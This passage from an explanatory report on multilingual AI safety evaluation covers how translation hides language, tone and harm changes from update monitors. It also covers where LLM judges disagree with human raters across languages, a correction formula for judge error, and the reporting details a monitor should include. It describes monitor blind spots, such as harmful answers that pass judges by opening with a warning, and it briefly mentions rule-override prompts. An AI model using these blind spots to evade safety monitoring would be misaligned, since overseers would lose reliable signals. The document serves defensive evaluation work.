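- **Language:** If an update makes a model answer Swahili prompts in English, the translated answer can look perfectly normal. In a joint test by several national AI safety institutes, models mixed languages in their answers in eight of the ten languages.
- **Tone:** The developers of HaloGuard found that translation models turn slang and terse messages into clean, formal prose unless instructed otherwise. An update that made answers ruder could therefore go unnoticed.
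- **Harm:** A translator may soften harmful text or refuse to translate it. HaloGuard's developers had one translator return a refusal in Swahili, which an English keyword filter failed to catch. A monitor could mistake such a refusal for the model's own and count a harmful answer as safe.

Translation also can't replace separate thresholds for token-level divergence, because that metric depends on the model's predictions for the original text. For finished answers, a developer can use both methods and have a person read the cases where the results differ. A separate check of the answer's language would catch the first problem in the list.

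### Where automated judges disagree with people

Safety evaluations often use another language model to judge answers, and that judge may also be less reliable in some languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the national institutes that compared a judge with human raters in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime, then tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

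The judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. In Farsi, French and Korean, the figure was between 6.7% and 8.9%, and in the other four languages it was 5% or less.

The judge and the human raters disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted these answers, but the raters didn't. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human rater thought it encouraged the test.

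Errors of this size can hide the differences the evaluation is meant to find. The human raters found that the share of acceptable answers in other languages was within about 10 to 15 points of English. If all the judge's errors in Japanese went in the same direction, they would shift the result by 18.9 points.

The ranking of languages is less certain because most languages had few raters and the main results come from a single run. Outside English, disagreements were most common on prompts that try to override a model's rules. The Cantonese test left out those prompts, so its low disagreement may reflect easier material.

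A newer judge seems more reliable overall. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge answers in ten languages. The model agreed with human raters on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300 answers, but the sample had only 30 answers per language. With 2 disagreements in 30 answers, the true disagreement rate could be from about 1% to 22%, so this check couldn't rule out a problem like the one in Japanese. The raters also relied on machine translation for some languages.

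Language models used as judges can fail almost completely in a language with little training data. HaloGuard's developers used one to check whether translated prompts kept their meaning. In Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate.

If people label a sample of answers in each language, the developer can correct for the judge's errors. Let $J$ be the share of all answers that the judge flags, and let $\mathrm{D}$ and $\mathrm{FA}$ be its detection and false-alarm rates on the labelled sample. The true share of unacceptable answers is then about

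$$r = \frac{J - \mathrm{FA}}{\mathrm{D} - \mathrm{FA}}$$

Suppose the judge flags 10% of answers in both English and Japanese, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in each. If it detects 90% of unacceptable answers in English but 60% in Japanese, the corrected shares of unacceptable answers are 9.1% in English and 13.8% in Japanese. Two languages with the same judged score can therefore differ considerably in safety.

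Models aren't always safest in English. In the joint test, safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker, but Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of 61 model configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in languages with little training data. Many of these configurations were the same model with different sampling settings, and 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok, so the 22 include far fewer independent models. The result is still a good reason to measure safety in each language instead of assuming that models are safest in English.

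Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in another language than in English. But a few serious mistranslations produced extreme results, so native speakers should read the prompts with the largest differences before anyone attributes those differences to the model.

### Industry guidance from July 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws on the joint test in its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The Forum advises developers to report results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, instead of combining them into one score. It also advises them to report how often raters disagreed and to validate automated judges in each language before relying on them.

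The Frontier Model Forum's guidance warns against relying only on machine-translated English tests, which can miss harms that have no English equivalent. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure could come from the model or from a guard around it. These recommendations fit the evidence well, but the Forum doesn't specify how many labelled answers each language needs or how much disagreement is acceptable, so a developer could follow the advice with 30 labelled answers per language and still miss a serious problem.

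### What a report should state

A score such as 0.06 means little without the details of how the developer measured it. This example shows what to report for a monitor based on embedding distance, with invented values:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Model's tokenizer | unchanged by the update; token premium 1 | unchanged by the update; token premium 1.4 |
| Encoder | name and version; unrelated answers average 0.45 similarity | same encoder; unrelated answers average 0.70 |
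| Unit | cosine distance, averaged over 500 prompts | the same |
| Null data | 199 pairs of runs of the unchanged model | the same |
| Threshold | 0.025, for a 5% false-alarm rate | 0.08, for a 5% false-alarm rate |
| False alarms on new null scores | 9 of 200 | 11 of 200 |
| Known harmful changes detected | 91 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

A report on token-level divergence would omit the encoder but state whether the score is a total or an average, and whether it is measured per token or per byte. A report on a guard model or an automated judge should use harmless texts with human labels as the null data and give the model's or judge's exact version. Any later change to the tokenizer, encoder or scoring software requires new null scores.

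The report should give counts as well as percentages so readers can judge the uncertainty. In this example, 64 detections out of 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 73%. The false-alarm rates are nearly equal, so reporting only those would make the monitor look fair, even though it misses about a third of harmful changes in Swahili, compared with a tenth in English.
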